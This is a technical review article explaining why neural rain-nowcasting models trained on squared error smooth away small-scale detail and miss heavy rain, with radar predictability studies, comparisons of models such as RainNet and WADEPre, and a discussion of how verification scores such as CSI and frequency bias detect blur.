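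*Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) derives the same optimum and applies it to each spatial scale separately, which can be done because the squared error of a whole map is the sum of the squared errors of its wave components. A network can therefore reduce its loss by damping 10 km detail while leaving 100 km structure nearly intact.

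The rule gives the best rescaling of an existing forecast, not a ceiling on skill, since further information can raise the correlation.

### How long rain patterns last

Radar meteorologists had measured these correlations long before neural networks were used for the task. In *Predictability of Precipitation Patterns*, Zawadzki and colleagues (1994) moved 11 radar patterns forward and found that the forecasts lost all skill after 40 to 112 minutes, depending on the case. How long skill lasted was related to the energy available for strong updraughts. The team warned that a single radar covers too narrow a range of scales to establish a firm link with the large-scale weather.

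Maps merged from many radars gave much longer times. In *Predictability of Precipitation as a Function of Scale from Large-Scale Radar Composites*, Germann and Zawadzki (2003) illustrate their method with one forecast from 30 July 1998, over a North American domain 2,720 km wide. They defined the limit of predictability as the time when the forecast's correlation with the observed map fell below $1/e$, or 0.37. The latest map reached this limit after roughly 4 hours when left in place and 7 hours when moved. When they first removed all detail smaller than 64 km, the moved map lasted 8 hours. These times are hours rather than the earlier minutes mostly because the patterns are larger. On a continental map, rain systems hundreds of kilometres across dominate the correlation, and a forecast can get those right while misplacing every storm inside them.

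Germann, Zawadzki and Turner (2006), in *Predictability of Precipitation from Continental Radar Images. Part IV*, extended the work from 143 to 1,424 hours of rain and separated two sources of uncertainty, the growth of precipitation and changes in storm motion. Changes in motion played a small but not negligible part. The moving-storm example therefore explains only some of the uncertainty on continental maps, where the growth and decay of rain matter more. Motion may well matter more for features of 10 or 20 km, since an error of a few kilometres is enough to ruin a forecast of them.

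The most detailed figures come from southeastern Australia. Foresti and Seed (2014), in *The effect of flow and orography on the spatial distribution*, used 9,578 radar maps of eastern Victoria, about 1,600 hours of rain on a 2 km grid. They split each map into bands of wavelengths, moved the bands along with the rain, and correlated them with the same bands ten minutes later. The lifetime of a band is the area under its curve of correlation against time. If the correlation decays exponentially, as they assumed, this equals the time it takes to fall to 0.37, and the correlation after a time $t$ is $e^{-t/\text{lifetime}}$. Combining their average lifetimes with the damping rule gives the amplitude that a minimum-error forecast would keep:

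| Central wavelength | Lifetime | Best amplitude after 30 min | After 1 h | After 2 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 km | 8.3 h | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 38 km | 2.7 h | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| 18 km | 50 min | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 8 km | 19 min | 0.21 | 0.04 | below 0.01 |
| 4 km | 8.3 min | 0.03 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |

Doubling the wavelength multiplies the lifetime by about 2.5. The 60 mm/h storm in the example varies mostly at wavelengths around 19 km, so in Victoria a minimum-error forecast would keep less than a third of that variation after an hour. After about 35 minutes, including an 18 km component at full strength gives a larger error than leaving it out. For an 8 km component, this happens after 13 minutes.

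These lifetimes are averages, and they vary a good deal with the weather. At 18 km the lifetime was 80 minutes in southeasterly flow and 34 minutes in strong northwesterlies, when more of the rain came from convection (rising warm air, which produces showers and thunderstorms). Lifetimes were also up to twice as long on the upwind slopes of mountains as on the downwind slopes. The figures at both ends of the table are less reliable. Foresti and Seed held the motion constant, which overstates lifetimes at the largest scales, and the 4 km lifetime is shorter than the ten minutes between maps. They also used the logarithm of the rain rate, so the correlations in mm/h may differ, and heavy rain may be less predictable than the table suggests. They cite Grecu and Krajewski (2000), who found that the most intense rain is the least predictable.

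Foresti and Seed report that attempts to forecast the growth and decay of rain from recent radar maps have brought little improvement, except where mountains force rain to form in the same places. They cite Radhakrishna and colleagues (2012), who found that patterns of growth and decay are predictable for only a tenth as long as the rain patterns.

Later work with other data supports this. *Spatial and temporal evaluation of radar rainfall nowcasting techniques on 1,533 events* compares several extrapolation methods over 12 lowland catchments of 6.5 to 957 km². The method with the longest average decorrelation times reached only 25 minutes for one-hour events and 116 minutes for 24-hour events. Simulating the physics of the atmosphere does not make the small scales predictable either. *A Study on the Scale Dependence of the Predictability of Precipitation Patterns* (Surcel, Zawadzki and Yau,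 2015) compared the members of an ensemble of storm-scale simulations that used radar data. Below a certain scale, the members' rain patterns were entirely unrelated, and that scale grew with lead time, reaching 300 km after 30 hours.

### Smoothing on purpose

After measuring which scales were unpredictable, meteorologists began to remove them. Turner, Zawadzki and Germann (2004), in *Predictability of Precipitation from Continental Radar Images. Part III*, designed filters that damp each scale according to its predictability. In four rain events over the United States, filtering raised the average correlation between the four-hour forecast and the observed map from 0.50 to 0.62. Multiplying the whole map by one factor would not have changed the correlation, so the gain came from damping some scales more than others. By the rule above, a full-strength forecast with a correlation of 0.50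 has a squared error equal to the entire variance of the rain, which is no better than a uniform map at the average rain rate. With a correlation of 0.62 and the best amplitude, the squared error falls to 62% of the variance.

Alan Seed's Spectral Prognosis, or S-PROG, builds the damping into the forecast itself. Seed and Keenan (2001), in *A Dynamic and Spatial Scaling Approach to Advection Forecasting*, describe the version that they tried out in Sydney. It first estimates how the rain is moving and splits the latest map, in dBZ, into bands of 128 to 256 km, 64 to 128 km, and so on down to twice the grid spacing. It then correlates each band with the same band in the two previous maps, after allowing for the movement. From these correlations it works out two weights, $\Phi_{k,1}$ and $\Phi_{k,2}$, and forecasts band $k$ from its last two states:

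$$\hat X_k(t+1) = \Phi_{k,1}\,X_k(t) + \Phi_{k,2}\,X_k(t-1)$$

If S-PROG used only one previous state, the weight would be the correlation $r_k$ over one time step, which is the amplitude that minimises squared error. After $n$ steps the band would have shrunk to $r_k^{\,n}$ of its original strength. Each band therefore decays towards its mean, the finest bands first. S-PROG recalculates the correlations with every new radar map, so it smooths fast-changing showers sooner than steady, widespread rain.

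As a last step, Seed and Keenan rescale the smoothed S-PROG forecast so that the area above 15 dBZ and the mean within that area match the latest observation. Zawadzki (2013) describes a similar sequence for the Canadian system MAPLE in *MAPLE, O-MAPLE, P-MAPLE, MAPLES*. The system first filters the map for the lowest squared error, which enlarges the rain area. It then removes the weakest rain, spreads the removed amount over the rest of the map and widens the range of intensities.

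The open-source library pysteps still offers S-PROG. By default, it adjusts all forecast intensities above a threshold to match the distribution in the latest radar map. This restores realistic intensities but adds no information about where the storm will be. For the single storm in the example, the adjustment would roughly undo the averaging. The highest values in the blurred patch lie at the most likely position, so they would become 60 mm/h again. With a position error of 6 km, the expected squared error would rise from 0.80 back towards 1.33.

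How much the damping helps depends on the use. In *Hydrological Evaluation of a Nowcasting Technique Applied to Flood Forecasting*, Berenguer, Davila and colleagues tested a method very similar to S-PROG against plain extrapolation in three rain events near Barcelona. Over four areas and three lead times up to an hour, the damped forecasts had the lower root mean squared error in 31 of 36 comparisons. When the researchers fed both sets of forecasts into a model of the river Besòs, the predicted flows were about equally good. Two hours ahead, for the whole 1,015 km² basin, plain extrapolation was slightly better in all three events. A river collects water from its whole catchment, so the fine detail that damping removes probably has little effect on its flow.

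### What a neural network adds

S-PROG smooths its forecasts because Seed wrote in a step that damps details according to their measured lifetimes. A network trained on squared error learns this damping from the loss alone, because weakening an unpredictable detail lowers the average error on the training maps.

Subich and colleagues observed this while training GraphCast, a network that forecasts global weather. They compared predicted and observed temperature patterns with a wavelength of about 400 km, about 1.5 km above the ground, and recorded their relative amplitude and correlation. After a brief initial adjustment, the two values stayed close together, consistent with the rule. The network first smoothed the patterns, then partly sharpened them as it learned to predict them. When training moved on to forecasts of up to three days, the forecasts at longer lead times became smoother.

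According to Subich and colleagues, networks of the usual designs learn to smooth fine scales faster than they learn to predict them. A finished model can therefore produce a smoother map than the uncertainty of the weather requires. If it has not reached the available skill, its fine scales correlate poorly with the actual weather, and the low amplitude it gives them can be exactly what minimises squared error at that correlation. Better training or more informative inputs could sharpen the map without raising the error.

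The design of the network seems to matter less. In *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026) ran ten global weather models with very different designs from 30 starting dates. All the models trained on MSE lost energy at small scales. Global models use a much coarser grid than radar nowcasts, so the wavelengths affected are different, but the energy is lost for the same reason.

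Ayzel and colleagues found that RainNet's radar rain forecasts at a lead time of five minutes had lost a significant part of their variation at scales of 16 km and below. They concluded that RainNet had learned an optimal level of smoothing. This roughly agrees with the Australian lifetimes, which imply that after five minutes a minimum-error forecast would keep 82% of the variance at 18 km, 59% at 8 km and 30% at 4 km. The comparison is loose because the climate is different and RainNet used a different loss function.

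When RainNet is run repeatedly on its own output, only the smoothing beyond the true loss of correlation is an artefact, although Ayzel and colleagues regard all the additional smoothing at longer lead times as one. If the correlation of a component falls by the same factor every five minutes, twelve rounds of the correct five-minute damping produce the correct one-hour damping. Repetition smooths too much where the correlation falls steeply at first and more slowly later. Random measurement error in the radar maps has this effect, because it lowers the correlation between two maps only once, however far apart in time they are, whereas RainNet would apply the corresponding damping in all twelve rounds. RainNet also receives maps smoother than any in its training data. A network trained directly on the longer lead time could avoid the excess smoothing.

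## What error-trained networks do with heavy rain

In tests published as recently as 2026, networks trained to minimise average error forecast light and moderate rain better than methods that move the latest radar map, but they rarely forecast the most intense rain. Averaging over uncertain outcomes accounts for some of the missing rain. The rest comes from how developers select the data, build the network and run it, and better training could recover that part.

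### RainNet in 2020

Ayzel and colleagues trained RainNet on data from German summers from 2006 to 2013, leaving out times when rain covered less than a tenth of the map. In the eleven test events, its advantage over the optical flow model at rates up to 5 mm/h was equivalent to 10 to 20 minutes of lead time, so a RainNet forecast for 40 minutes ahead would be about as good as an optical flow forecast for 20 to 30 minutes ahead.

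At 15 mm/h the two models had a similar CSI five minutes ahead, but at longer lead times RainNet failed completely. It could have misplaced the heavy rain or lost it altogether. The fractions skill score helps to distinguish the two, because it compares the forecast and observed shares of cells above a threshold within a window, so small displacements have little effect. A perfect forecast scores 1. With windows 20 km wide, RainNet's score at 15 mm/h fell from 0.71 at five minutes to 0.04 at half an hour, while the optical flow model's fell from 0.89 to 0.50. RainNet had lost almost all the downpours by then, whereas the optical flow forecasts still contained some, many of them slightly out of place.

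At 5 mm/h, the size of the scoring window also affects which method does better. An hour ahead, RainNet scored slightly higher than optical flow cell by cell (0.32 against 0.30) but lower in 20 km windows (0.54 against 0.64). RainNet's training loss compared single cells, so forecasting a storm close to the right place did not reduce the loss.

When RainNet forecast an hour ahead by using its own output as input, its loss of variation spread from 16 km to scales of up to 32 km. The optical flow maps lost variation only at scales below 4 km, at every lead time. Ayzel and colleagues also tried to train the network directly for longer lead times, but the training had difficulty converging, so they had no direct forecast for comparison.

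### RainNet2024 and warning thresholds

Ayzel and Heistermann (2025), in *Training of AI-based nowcasting models for rainfall early warning*, built a stronger successor, RainNet2024. They trained it on MSE in plain rain rates, without the logarithm, and replaced the half of the network that compresses the maps with a more efficient design from image recognition. They also reduced the maps to 256 by 256 km and trained only on data from a catalogue of heavy rain in Germany, using 19,613 events that were most extreme over six hours or less. RainNet2024 still forecasts five minutes at a time and feeds each forecast back in to make the next.

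The German Weather Service issues its warnings for hourly totals of 15, 25 and 40 mm, so Ayzel and Heistermann judged every model on the total for the coming hour. For each threshold they also trained a separate network, RainNet2024-S, which only marks the cells where the total will reach it. Its loss is a smooth version of the CSI. Ayzel and Heistermann give these CSI values for events in 2019 and 2020:

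| Hourly total | Share of test cells | Persistence | pysteps | RainNet (2020) | RainNet2024 | RainNet2024-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 4.27% | 0.215 | 0.285 | 0.205 | 0.340 | 0.402 |
| 10 mm | 1.26% | 0.113 | 0.142 | 0.028 | 0.182 | 0.246 |
| 15 mm | 0.44% | 0.069 | 0.077 | 0.000 | 0.094 | 0.160 |
| 25 mm | 0.09% | 0.030 | 0.023 | 0.000 | 0.016 | 0.076 |
| 40 mm | 0.01% | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.021 |

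The original RainNet had no skill at the lowest warning level. RainNet2024 beat both persistence and pysteps, which here only moves the latest rainfall map, up to 15 mm. From 20 mm upwards it fell behind persistence, though none of the three had much skill at those amounts.

RainNet2024 detected 49% of the cells with at least 5 mm of rain, 13% of those with at least 15 mm and 0.4% of those with at least 40 mm. Its frequency bias, the number of cells forecast above a threshold divided by the number observed, was about 0.88 at 5 mm, 0.33 at 15 mm, 0.08 at 25 mm and 0.03 at 40 mm. These values are calculated from the probability of detection (POD) and the false alarm ratio (FAR) as POD/(1 − FAR), and a value below 1 means that the model forecasts the event too rarely.

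RainNet2024-S did better at every threshold. It need not know more about the storms to do so, because the CSI rewards a different forecast from squared error. Suppose a forecaster considers marking one more cell, which has a chance $p$ of reaching the threshold. Marking it adds $p$ to the expected hits. The sum of hits, misses and false alarms grows by only $1-p$, because a hit replaces a miss that the sum already included. The CSI therefore rises whenever

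$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \text{CSI}, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{\text{CSI}}{1+\text{CSI}}$$

At a CSI of 0.16, the forecaster should mark every cell where the chance of heavy rain is above 14%. If a cell near that threshold would otherwise stay dry, its mean rainfall reaches the 15 mm warning level only when the possible downpour exceeds 100 mm. A network trained on squared error would therefore normally forecast much less than 15 mm there, which is correct under its own loss.

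The extra detections come with false alarms. At 25 mm, RainNet2024-S caught 14% of the cells, but 78% of the cells it marked were false alarms, and at 40 mm this rose to 95%. The test includes only heavy rain events, so it doesn't count any model's false alarms on other days.

### Two networks below persistence in the Netherlands

Reulen and Mehrkanoon (2024), in *GA-SmaAt-GNet*, ran a similar test with Dutch radar maps. They defined extreme rain as more than 20 mm in an hour, which most Dutch drainage systems can't handle. They trained on maps from 1998 to 2016, tested on maps from 2017 to 2022, and kept only hours when more than half the area was wet, about 2.5% of the archive.

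Their two standard networks were RainNet with its usual loss and SmaAt-UNet, a compact U-Net trained on MSE. Both had less than half the MSE of persistence, and both beat it at 10 mm, with a CSI of 0.10 for RainNet and 0.14 for SmaAt-UNet against 0.08 for persistence. Above 20 mm, persistence had the highest CSI at 0.0098, followed by RainNet at 0.0090 and SmaAt-UNet at 0.0004. The gap between the first two is too small to mean much, but SmaAt-UNet missed almost all of the extreme rain.

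A third network, SmaAt-GNet, shows that training on squared error did not make this result inevitable. It adds a second input branch to SmaAt-UNet for masks that mark where the hourly total exceeded 1 mm, 2 mm and so on up to 25 mm. The masks come from the same kind of radar maps the network already receives, so they present existing information in another form. Reulen and Mehrkanoon also trained this network on MSE. Its MSE was 1.6% lower than SmaAt-UNet's, so SmaAt-UNet had not reached the lowest squared error available. Its CSI above 20 mm also rose, to 0.028. The full GA-SmaAt-GNet adds a second network during training, which learns to tell forecasts from real maps. It had the lowest MSE of all and the highest CSI above 20 mm, at 0.043, though that is still a very poor forecast of extreme rain.

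### Too much rain and still too smooth

A blurred forecast can still contain enough rain in total. *MS-nowcasting* (Klocek, Dong and colleagues, 2021) describes a ConvLSTM that Microsoft deployed for the United States and Europe to forecast up to six hours ahead. Its loss was the average of MAE and MSE, weighted according to rain intensity. Over the first two hours, the basic version had a 17% lower MAE than optical flow.

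This basic version forecast too much rain, especially at long lead times. When Klocek and colleagues added the output of a physical simulation as an input, the network forecast too little. The best version used the simulation and a radar map five times as wide. Klocek and colleagues thought its forecasts looked too smooth and attributed this to the loss function. In one example, it captured the general development of a line of thunderstorms but made the storms too weak.

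The excess rain has at least two possible explanations. Weights that favour heavy rain raise the best forecast above the mean, and a blurred map spreads light rain over a wider area. The highest threshold tested was about 1 mm/h, so the results do not show which explanation applies or how often the network forecast heavy rain.

*Physics-Based Deep Spatiotemporal Hyperlocal Radar Nowcasting with a Multi-Variable U-Net* (2026) reports a near-neutral frequency bias for a newer U-Net, but the forecast maps lose fine detail as the lead time grows. The evidence has a similar gap because the highest threshold is 30 dBZ, well below a downpour. A network can cover about the right area at such thresholds and still underestimate the peak intensity of every storm.

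### Severe storms in the tests of 2026

In *IMPA-Net*, Cui, He and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts of heavier rain, from 6 minutes to two hours ahead. They used radar maps of Jiangsu in eastern China from the warm seasons of 2019 to 2021. They trained six existing networks, including RainNet and SmaAt-UNet, to minimise MSE using the same inputs, and compared them with pysteps on 2,585 sequences. Their threshold for "severe" is 45 dBZ, which they equate with about 20 mm/h.

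| | CSI, 20 dBZ | POD, 45 dBZ | FAR, 45 dBZ | Frequency bias, 45 dBZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pysteps | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Six networks trained on MSE | 0.50–0.54 | 0.02–0.06 | 0.22–0.43 | 0.03–0.12 |

All six networks beat pysteps on light rain. But they forecast severe echoes at most an eighth as often as the radar observed them, and for most of the networks the severe CSI was close to zero after 48 to 72 minutes. Their severe forecasts were right 57% to 78% of the time, compared with 18% for pysteps, which keeps moving storms that have already died. Conditional means should behave this way, because they are high only where heavy rain is likely. Training in dBZ also lowered the networks' forecasts more than training in mm/h would have. Ravuri and colleagues had seen similar blur in the networks they compared with their generative model.

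Cui and colleagues' own network, IMPA-Net, combines a new design, rearranged inputs and a loss that penalises underestimates of strong echoes more than overestimates. It detected 12.8% of severe cells, compared with 6.6% without the new loss and 3.8% for the basic network with none of the three changes. The difference between 3.8% and 6.6% suggests some gain from the design and inputs alone, but it may be within the variation between training runs, because the same basic type of network, also trained on MSE, detected 5.7% in the main comparison. The loss had a larger effect, but even with it, IMPA-Net's CSI for severe echoes was 0.084, slightly below the 0.093 of pysteps.

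*WADEPre* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps MSE as the main part of the loss but changes the network's design. The network splits each map into a coarse part and fine details, forecasts them separately and recombines them. On Shanghai radar data, forecasting up to 72 minutes ahead, it had a CSI of 0.202 at 40 dBZ, compared with 0.001 for an ordinary ConvLSTM. Its squared error was also 27% lower, so the ConvLSTM missed far more heavy rain than minimising squared error required.

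The best networks were closer together on the American data. WADEPre had a CSI of 0.116 at the highest threshold, against 0.082 for AlphaPre, another recent network, but this time WADEPre's squared error was about 4% higher. Liu and colleagues attribute the higher error to the double penalty on sharp but misplaced storms.

Forecasts of daily rain also miss peaks, although the evidence for this is less direct. Breeze in Busan's *What an Accurate Rainfall Forecast Can Still Miss* (2026) describes a study in which Hong and colleagues compared the global network GraphCast with a physical simulation on ten of South Korea's wettest days in summer 2020. GraphCast matched the general pattern of the rain better, with a median correlation of 0.54 against 0.46 for a simulation on a similar grid. But it missed peaks of more than 100 mm in 24 hours on eight of the ten days.

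Part of the shortfall lay over the Sobaek Mountains, where gauges recorded about 20 mm more rain than in a nearby comparison region. GraphCast produced 8 mm of this extra rain, and the simulation produced 12 to 18 mm, depending on its grid. Averaging over storm positions preserves the total rain, so it is unlikely to explain a deficit of this size over a fixed mountain range. The choice of days explains some of the deficit, because even an unbiased forecast looks too low on days picked for being wet. GraphCast's coarse grid explains at most part of it, because when Hong and colleagues averaged the finer simulations onto a 27 km grid, the simulations still reproduced 64% to 88% of the extra rain, compared with 42% for GraphCast.

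Finer training data may help. The same report cites a study of December 2025 in which a regional network with a 6 km grid represented heavy rain in the western United States more realistically than a coarser global one. The regional network still underestimated some of the largest totals.

### Separating the causes

Part of the underestimation by SmaAt-UNet and the Shanghai ConvLSTM was avoidable, because SmaAt-GNet and WADEPre captured more heavy rain in the same tests with a lower squared error. In the American comparison, the network that captured more heavy rain had a higher squared error. The theory predicts this trade-off once a network is near its limit, but neither network in that comparison had necessarily reached it.

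Averaging over uncertain outcomes should weaken heavy rain more at longer lead times and leave it only where it is nearly certain. The six networks in Jiangsu fit both predictions, but a badly trained network might too, and neither CSI nor overall MAE can separate the two explanations. A more direct test would collect all the cells where a network forecast, say, 10 mm/h and average the rain observed there. If the average were 10 mm/h, the forecasts for those cells would match the mean, and only better information could sharpen them. If it were 15 mm/h, the forecasts would be too low, and raising them would reduce the squared error.

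Better information does seem to help with heavy rain. *Temporal Context Conditioning for Seasonality-Aware Precipitation Nowcasting of High-Intensity Rainfall* (2026) adds the season and the time of day to the inputs of SmaAt-UNet. At 20 mm/h, the extended network had the best result on every threshold score reported. The season and time of day provide information about how a storm is likely to develop that a short run of radar maps may not, which narrows the range of outcomes the network has to average over.

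Repeatedly feeding a network its own output (recursion) probably worsens the blur, but the blur also occurs without it. SmaAt-UNet produces its twelve maps in one step and still lost nearly all the extreme Dutch rain. RainNet2024 forecasts five minutes at a time, as the original RainNet did, yet it detected 13% of the cells with 15 mm in an hour, where the original had no skill. Recursion alone therefore cannot explain the original's failure. RainNet2024-S forecasts the whole hour at once, but its loss and target also differ, so its advantage does not show how much recursion matters.

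The effect of having little heavy rain in the training data is harder to isolate. More examples help the network learn the best forecast under squared error without changing that forecast. Selecting only heavy events can change it, because the selection can remove occasions when a threatening storm produced no rain. In the earlier example, 40 mm/h falls on 30 of 100 occasions and the best forecast is 12 mm/h. If the developer discards half of the 70 dry occasions, the best forecast on the remaining data is 18.5 mm/h, which is too high for ordinary use. RainNet2024's improvement could come from more examples, from this shift, or from its new loss, scale, network and map size, because all of these changed together. Reulen and Mehrkanoon suspect that a lack of examples caused their networks' weak results for heavy winter rain, but they add that such rain also differs in kind from summer showers.

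Limited capacity seems less important, at least for these U-Nets. Ayzel and Heistermann tried enlarging the compressing half of RainNet2024 and found no significant improvement. Quantile training lowered the MSE of van Nieuwkoop and Mehrkanoon's small Dutch U-Net, so its size had not been limiting its accuracy. SmaAt-GNet's masks and WADEPre's separate treatment of fine detail suggest that a network's design can matter even when its size does not.

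Radar errors affect both the training and the scores. According to Reulen and Mehrkanoon, most of the extremely high values in the Dutch archive are echoes from the ground rather than rain. They occur when sharp changes in temperature and humidity bend the radar beam downward. A network is unlikely to predict such an echo from earlier rain, and an echo missing from its forecast is scored as a missed downpour. If the echo stays in the same place, persistence forecasts it correctly, which could inflate its scores at the highest thresholds. Comparing the forecasts with rain gauges at those thresholds would show how many of the missed downpours were real.

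## How average error ranks forecasts, and which scores detect blur

Suppose a radar map has 10,000 cells, each 1 km across. A storm of 10 by 10 cells brings 40 mm/h, and the rest of the map is dry. Forecast A shows the same storm entirely in the wrong place. Forecast B shows no rain. Forecast C shows 10 mm/h over a block of 20 by 20 cells that includes the storm, so its total rainfall is correct.

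| Forecast | MSE | MAE | CSI at 5 mm/h | CSI at 20 mm/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: misplaced storm | 32 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| B: no rain | 16 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| C: smeared storm | 12 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0 |

The smear has the lowest MSE and the empty map has the lowest MAE. Forecast A, the only one that contains a downpour, has the highest error on both measures. At 20 mm/h, the CSI is zero for all three.

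### The double penalty

Forecast B is wrong in the 100 cells where the storm fell. Forecast A is wrong in those cells and in the 100 cells where it put the storm, so its MSE and MAE are both twice as high. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score* (Antonio, 2026) gives an equivalent test: a score is subject to the double penalty if a forecaster can improve it by making the forecast less variable than the observed rain.

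Each kilometre that the forecast storm moves sideways from its true position adds 3.2 to the MSE. At 4 km the MSE is 12.8, already higher than the smear's, even though the forecast still covers 60 of the 100 storm cells and has a CSI of 0.43 at 20 mm/h. Beyond 5 km, the forecast has a higher MSE and MAE than a forecast of no rain. From 10 km, the forecast and actual storms no longer overlap and the error stops growing, so a storm 10 km off scores the same as one 80 km off, although a flood forecaster would treat those two errors very differently.

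Small features reach this point sooner than large ones. Garg and colleagues represent a feature as a wave of amplitude $A$. If the forecast shifts a wave of length $\lambda$ by a distance $\Delta$, the mean squared error is

$$A^2\left[1-\cos(2\pi\Delta/\lambda)\right]$$

Leaving the wave out adds $A^2/2$ to the mean squared error. Misplacing it therefore adds more error than omitting it once the shift exceeds a sixth of the wavelength, which is 3 km for an 18 km wave and 17 km for a 100 km wave. Garg and colleagues calculate that a 50 km shift causes 1,600 times as much error for a thunderstorm system as for a planetary wave. They use an approximation for small shifts; the full formula gives about 1,300.

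Probability forecasts have a similar crossover. In *A dataset of one-dimensional idealized probabilistic fields* (2026), shifted forecasts of an event did about as well as a forecast of no event when the shift was about 15, on every score used.

### How dry cells hide storm errors

Because most cells are dry, small errors in them can outweigh a missed storm under MAE. A fourth forecast for the example map could get the storm exactly right but show a false drizzle of 0.5 mm/h in the 9,900 dry cells. Its MAE would be 0.495, worse than the empty map's 0.4. MSE ranks the two correctly, at 0.25 against 16, because squaring gives the drizzle errors very little weight compared with the missed storm.

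Averaging over many maps dilutes storm errors further. Suppose one map in ten contains the storm. The first model misses it, with an MAE of 0.4 on that map, and has an MAE of 0.10 on the nine quieter maps. The second forecasts the storm perfectly but has an MAE of 0.15 on the other nine. The first model has the lower overall MAE, at 0.130 against 0.135.

### Smoothing a finished forecast

A forecaster can lower the squared error without learning anything new about the weather. Suppose the forecast shows the right storm 8 km too far west, and the forecaster replaces each cell with the average of the 11 by 11 cells around it:

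| | Original forecast | Smoothed forecast |
|---|---|---|
| MSE | 25.6 | 16.6 |
| MAE | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Highest rain rate (mm/h) | 40 | 33 |
| CSI at 1 mm/h | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| CSI at 20 mm/h | 0.11 | 0.03 |

Smoothing lowers the MSE by 35%. It raises the CSI for light rain, because the wider patch of forecast rain covers 70 of the storm's 100 cells instead of 20. The CSI for heavy rain falls, because only 52 forecast cells still reach 20 mm/h and 48 of them are in the wrong place. The MAE hardly changes, since only a map with less rain would lower it much.

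Evaluators can produce a similar gain by coarsening the maps before scoring them. In *ForeSay*, Ling, Luo and colleagues (2026) scored the same forecasts on a 256 by 256 grid and again after reducing forecasts and observations to 128 by 128. On the French data, the CSI averaged over all thresholds rose from 0.415 to 0.447. It also rose on two of the other three datasets. Ling and colleagues warn against comparing values from the two grids.

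Their comparison of networks on SEVIR, an archive of American storms, has the same trade-off between light and heavy rain. The thresholds refer to the amount of liquid water in the column of air, on a scale from 0 to 255. LPIPS measures how different two images look, using features from a network trained on photographs, and lower is better. These are four of the networks:

| Network | CSI at 16 | CSI at 219 | LPIPS |
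|---|---|---|---|
| FlowCast | 0.708 | 0.064 | 0.263 |
| AlphaPre | 0.698 | 0.054 | 0.352 |
| PDRF | 0.682 | 0.120 | 0.207 |
| DiffCast | 0.659 | 0.075 | 0.198 |

PDRF and DiffCast, whose maps look more like real ones, have lower CSI for weak echoes and higher CSI for strong ones. This is only a tendency, because a more skilful network can do better on both. SDIR, another network in the comparison, has a higher CSI than DiffCast at both thresholds.

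### Model rankings and the choice of a final model

The double penalty can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose the observed variance at a single spatial scale is 1. A forecast that has a correlation of 0.6 with the observations and keeps its full amplitude has a squared error of 2(1 − 0.6) = 0.80. Another forecast has a correlation of only 0.5, but damping it to the amplitude that minimises squared error reduces its error to 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. The less informative forecast scores better, and the full-amplitude forecast would need a correlation above 0.625 to beat it.

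Subich and colleagues warn that a global weather model can win an ordinary comparison because its forecasts are better smoothed rather than more skilful, even when the evaluator first reduces the resolution. They note that GraphCast's developers also compared models after optimally smoothing each model's forecasts. In the example, optimal damping lowers the first forecast's error to 0.64, which restores the correct ranking.

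Ling and colleagues compared their own system, ForeSay, with thirteen others on Swedish radar data at lead times of up to 80 minutes. FlowCast had the best average CRPS, a score that equals the MAE when the forecast is a single map. But at 6.3 mm/h its CSI was 0.009, the lowest of all fourteen, while ForeSay's was 0.136. Because ForeSay's developers ran the test, it may understate FlowCast's performance, but the two scores still rank the same forecasts differently. ForeSay had the lowest CRPS at 5 and 10 minutes, when storms have had little time to drift from their forecast positions, and FlowCast had the lowest from 20 minutes onwards.

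Developers face the same problem when they choose a final model. Training produces many versions of a network, and developers usually keep the one with the lowest error on validation data, cases that they don't use to adjust the parameters. *Do Echo Top Heights Improve Deep Learning Nowcasts?* (2025) used about an eighth of its training sequences for validation, to decide when to stop training and when to change the learning rate.

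If the validation error is MSE, a model version that produces the smear in forecast C scores 12 and ranks ahead of one that places storms 4 km off, which scores 12.8. Developers who change the training loss but still select on MSE may therefore discard the sharper versions they were trying to produce.

### Frequency bias by threshold

Spatial verification methods compare whole patterns instead of single cells. Lagerquist and Ebert-Uphoff, in *Can We Integrate Spatial Verification Methods into Neural Network Loss Functions*, note that atmospheric scientists had worked on such methods for a decade but still trained almost all their networks cell by cell. The simplest check for blur is to count the cells above each threshold, which requires no spatial method.

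The frequency bias is the forecast count divided by the observed count. For the smear, it is 4 at 5 mm/h and 0 at 20 mm/h. Blurred forecasts typically have a frequency bias above 1 for light rain and below 1 for heavy rain.

Frequency bias does not depend on where the rain falls, so forecast A has a perfect value of 1 at every threshold even though its storm is misplaced. The intensity adjustment in pysteps can also bring the frequency bias closer to 1 without correcting a storm's position.

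Frequency bias is most useful alongside the CSI, because over-forecasting can raise the CSI. ForeSay produces eight versions of each forecast and shows heavy rain where enough of them agree. Ling and colleagues varied the number that had to agree, using data they had set aside for such choices:

| Versions that must agree | CSI at 6.3 mm/h | Frequency bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.176 | 1.92 |
| 2 | 0.174 | 1.05 |
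| 4 | 0.127 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.042 | 0.12 |

The setting with the highest critical success index (CSI) predicted heavy rain over nearly twice the observed area. The chosen setting, two votes, had almost the same CSI and predicted about the right area.

The bias also depends on which cases are in the test. In *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation*, Metzl, Kapsreiter and colleagues (2026) found that the same model seemed to forecast too little rain on a test set with a lot of rain, but forecast too much light rain on a representative one.

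### The power spectrum and effective resolution

The power spectrum measures blur at each scale. An analyst splits the forecast map into waves, adds up the squared amplitudes at each wavelength, and divides each sum by the corresponding sum for the observed map. The forecast varies too little at scales where this ratio is below 1 and too much where it is above 1.

Effective resolution summarises this curve as a single number, which depends on how much loss of power the analyst accepts. Subich and colleagues set the limit at 25% and call the choice somewhat arbitrary. By this measure, GraphCast's five-day forecasts had an effective resolution of about 1,250 km, although the model's grid spacing is a quarter of a degree, or roughly 28 km.

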